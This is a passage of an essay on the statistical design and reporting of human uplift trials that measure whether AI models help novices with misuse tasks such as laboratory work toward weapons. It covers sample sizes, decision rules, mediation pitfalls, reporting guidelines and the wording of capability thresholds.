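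With four groups of 240, the trial needs 960 people, about six times as many as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. If that is too expensive, the developer should drop the two groups with kits and keep the other two at full size, because those two are needed to answer the question about release. Even with 240 people each, the estimate from the groups with kits would be rough. If 20% succeeded without the new model and 24% with it, the interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +11 percentage points.

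The protocol also needs a decision rule. If 4% of the comparison group and 12% of the new model's users succeeded, the interval for the difference would run from about 3 to 13 points. That would be clear evidence of uplift, but not of uplift above 5 points. A cautious rule is to add safeguards unless the whole interval lies below 5 points.

The remaining entries cover what happens after assignment. The main analysis is by intention to treat and counts people who give up as failures. The researchers also report how many people broke the rules on AI, and calculate bounds to allow for people who left because of illness. They need to record carefully why people leave, so that they can tell illness from giving up. ICH notes that "loss to follow-up" may mean that a patient stopped because the treatment wasn't working. Likewise, someone in an uplift trial who stops answering emails may have got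 stuck.

### What existing standards ask for

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 set of 33 guidelines, asks researchers to map how a feature of the AI affects the user's interaction with it, then an "intermediate process", and finally the outcome. It also asks them to list ways the AI might fail to help, such as people not using it or its errors spreading through the work, and to explain how they would detect each one. According to the guidelines, a null result can't be interpreted without such a map, and researchers should make claims about mechanisms only when their study tests a mechanism directly.

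The guidelines are less reliable on what happens after assignment. They recommend collecting baseline data before randomisation, because collecting it later introduces bias, and making intention-to-treat the main analysis. But none of the 33 warns against adjusting for variables that the AI could have affected. One, titled "Control for and measure participant effort", recommends reporting results with and without adjustment for time, on the grounds that AI access may increase motivation and so confound the estimate.

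Motivation that comes from AI access is a mediator, not a confounder. Suppose 30% of people persist with a task without AI and 60% persist when they have AI. In both groups, 20% of those who persist succeed, and nobody else does. AI doubles the success rate from 6% to 12%, but a comparison of people who made the same effort finds no effect. Keeping people going may be one of the most important ways AI helps misuse. Measuring effort is useful, but researchers shouldn't present the effort-adjusted result as a more accurate estimate of uplift.

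Two other recommendations need similar care. One counts participants as compliant if, for example, they use the assigned AI for more than 80% of tasks. A cut-off that high can bias the estimated effect on compliers. The other allows researchers to exclude participants by performance if they registered the rule beforehand. Registration stops researchers from choosing the rule to suit the results, but the rule is still biased if AI affects performance.

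The guidelines also recommend treating new claims as established only when the p-value is below 0.005, rather than the usual 0.05. That reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. Detecting a rise from 4% to 12% would take about 300 people per arm instead of 180. In a misuse study, missing a real effect may be more dangerous than a false alarm, so this threshold is a poor default for deciding whether a model is safe. The guidelines also advise researchers to treat p-values as a continuous measure of evidence and to report effect sizes with intervals.

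A separate reporting standard, the AGReMA statement, covers mediation analyses, which estimate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Lee, Cashin and colleagues developed it because such analyses were poorly reported, and published it in *A Guideline for Reporting Mediation Analyses of Randomized Trials and Observational Studies*. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines for health research, lists it as covering mediation analyses whether they are a study's primary or secondary purpose. An uplift study that reports a mediation analysis should follow it. But a trial that only supplies a step, or drops the people who failed at it, doesn't report a mediation analysis, so its researchers may never consult AGReMA.

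McCaslin and colleagues wrote their reporting standard, STREAM, for benchmarks in chemistry and biology. They acknowledge that it doesn't cover everything an uplift study should report, but add provisional advice based on interviews with people who have run such studies. They note a trade-off between studying a whole path and studying one step in depth, and ask researchers to explain how they chose the task and what the study has enough statistical power to show. Several interviewees also recommended recording participants' education, background and experience with AI, partly so that analysts can adjust for them. McCaslin and colleagues don't specify that researchers should record these before assigning participants to groups.

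Researchers can follow both the 33 guidelines and STREAM's advice without listing each step and its status, so readers may not learn that the researchers supplied the step where AI might have helped most. The list in the invented protocol would take up half a page.

Two of STREAM's requirements for benchmarks would also improve uplift studies. Developers should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and which results would have led them to a higher estimate of risk. McCaslin and colleagues also ask whether developers registered these criteria beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. Registering with a third party suits misuse studies, because a full public protocol could help someone plan an attack. Researchers could give the full protocol to a government institute and publish a redacted version with a statement from the institute.

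### Describing or testing

Some researchers doubt that uplift studies should estimate an effect at all. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the report on the ten-person pilot at Los Alamos, argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for these studies because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. The researchers recommend describing what happens in detail instead, including the number and type of mistakes at each stage, and giving observations of people at work as much weight as the numbers. They also argue that regulators and developers don't currently use these studies for "go/no-go" decisions that require a single answer.

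The Los Alamos researchers' observations show what a success rate can miss. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with video and voice kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. A later text-based model seemed to avoid this, but its answers were so long that they slowed people down. The researchers suggest that refusing to give instructions for particular laboratory equipment might limit misuse, an idea they would not have reached by recording only who finished.

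But description can't replace an estimate. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the whole task, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about half the time. An observer in the room might form a strong impression that AI helped, but these results are only weak evidence that it did. Differences between people make an estimate less precise, which is a reason to recruit more people and report the uncertainty.

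The pilot report also proposes a rule for sample size. The AI group should be about as large as one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure, so a 1% chance of giving up suggests 100 people. The aim is to detect success that occurs about 1% of the time. But the chance of giving up is not the chance of success, and even if both were 1%, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including any success. Raising that to 95% would take about 300 people. And without a comparison group, researchers couldn't tell from a single success whether AI had caused it.

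Someone deciding whether to release a model has to weigh the added risk against the benefits and the cost of safeguards. Deployment decisions therefore require effect sizes, as the guidelines state. The claim that nobody uses uplift studies this way was already doubtful when the pilot report appeared in December 2025, since Anthropic had compared its trial results with numerical limits in May 2025. The Los Alamos argument is most convincing against reducing a study to a yes-or-no significance test. Researchers can avoid that by reporting an effect with its interval, and they can use their observations to explain the effect and decide what to test next.

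### How thresholds word "uplift"

AI developers publish capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. A study can show that a model has crossed a threshold only if it measures what the threshold describes. The guidelines report that many thresholds describe increases in human capabilities ambiguously and don't specify whether the people in the comparison already have AI assistance. They also find that Anthropic uses "uplift" mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and doesn't define it by a method.

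Small differences in wording can change which steps a threshold covers, as these invented examples show.

| Invented threshold | What it covers | Evidence that could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| "Significantly helps novices make and use a known weapon" | The whole path after the decision to try | Results from several stages, combined under stated assumptions |
| "Significantly raises novices' success at laboratory work" | One step | A trial that supplies the laboratory and materials |
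| "Gives expert-level advice on laboratory problems" | The model alone | A benchmark that compares the model with experts |
| "Substantially increases expected harm" | The whole path, the number of attempts and the damage | A risk model that uses trial results as inputs |

A single uplift trial could settle only the second. For the first, a large effect at one step would be a reason for caution, but a null result there couldn't show that the model was below the threshold.

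A numerical threshold is useful only if it also specifies the quantity being measured. In May 2025, Anthropic treated an uplift of 2.8 times or less as acceptable and applied that limit to scores for written plans. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the Bayesian model estimated a success ratio of 1.42 for a "typical" task, and the upper end of its interval was 2.62. This doesn't show that the models were under Anthropic's limit, because a plan's score and the share of people who complete laboratory work are different quantities, and nobody has shown that a given ratio represents the same risk for both.

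A threshold that a trial could test would read more like the invented protocol: "Stronger safeguards apply unless a trial shows that access to the model adds less than 5 percentage points to the share of science graduates who complete the reference task, compared with internet search and freely downloadable models." Readers could see which part of the path this threshold covers and that it leaves out the rest.

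### Questions for a reader

Someone reading a claim about uplift, whether in a system card or a news report, can ask:

1. Where did the path start and end, and which steps in between did the researchers supply or block?
2. What could the comparison group use, and did that include any AI?
3. Does the outcome measure success at the task, or something earlier, such as the quality of a plan?
4. Does the main result include everyone as assigned, without adjusting for anything the AI could have changed?
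5. How many people succeeded in each arm, and what are the intervals for the difference and the ratio?
6. Did the researchers choose the outcome, the analysis and the decision rule before they saw the data?
7. If they found no effect, how large an effect could they have missed?

The last question matters most when few people succeed. Suppose that in each arm of a trial, 5 of 100 people succeed. The estimated difference is zero, but the 95% interval runs from about −6 to +6 percentage points, and the interval for the ratio runs from about 0.3 to 3.3. The researchers can say that an increase of much more than 6 points is unlikely for people like their participants when the same steps are held fixed. They can't say that AI makes no difference, because the data are compatible with AI tripling the success rate, for example from 2% to 6%.

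If an increase of less than 10 points wouldn't change the decision, this null result is reassuring. If an increase of 3 points would change it, the result is inconclusive, and the developer should either run a larger trial or act as though the model might provide that much uplift.
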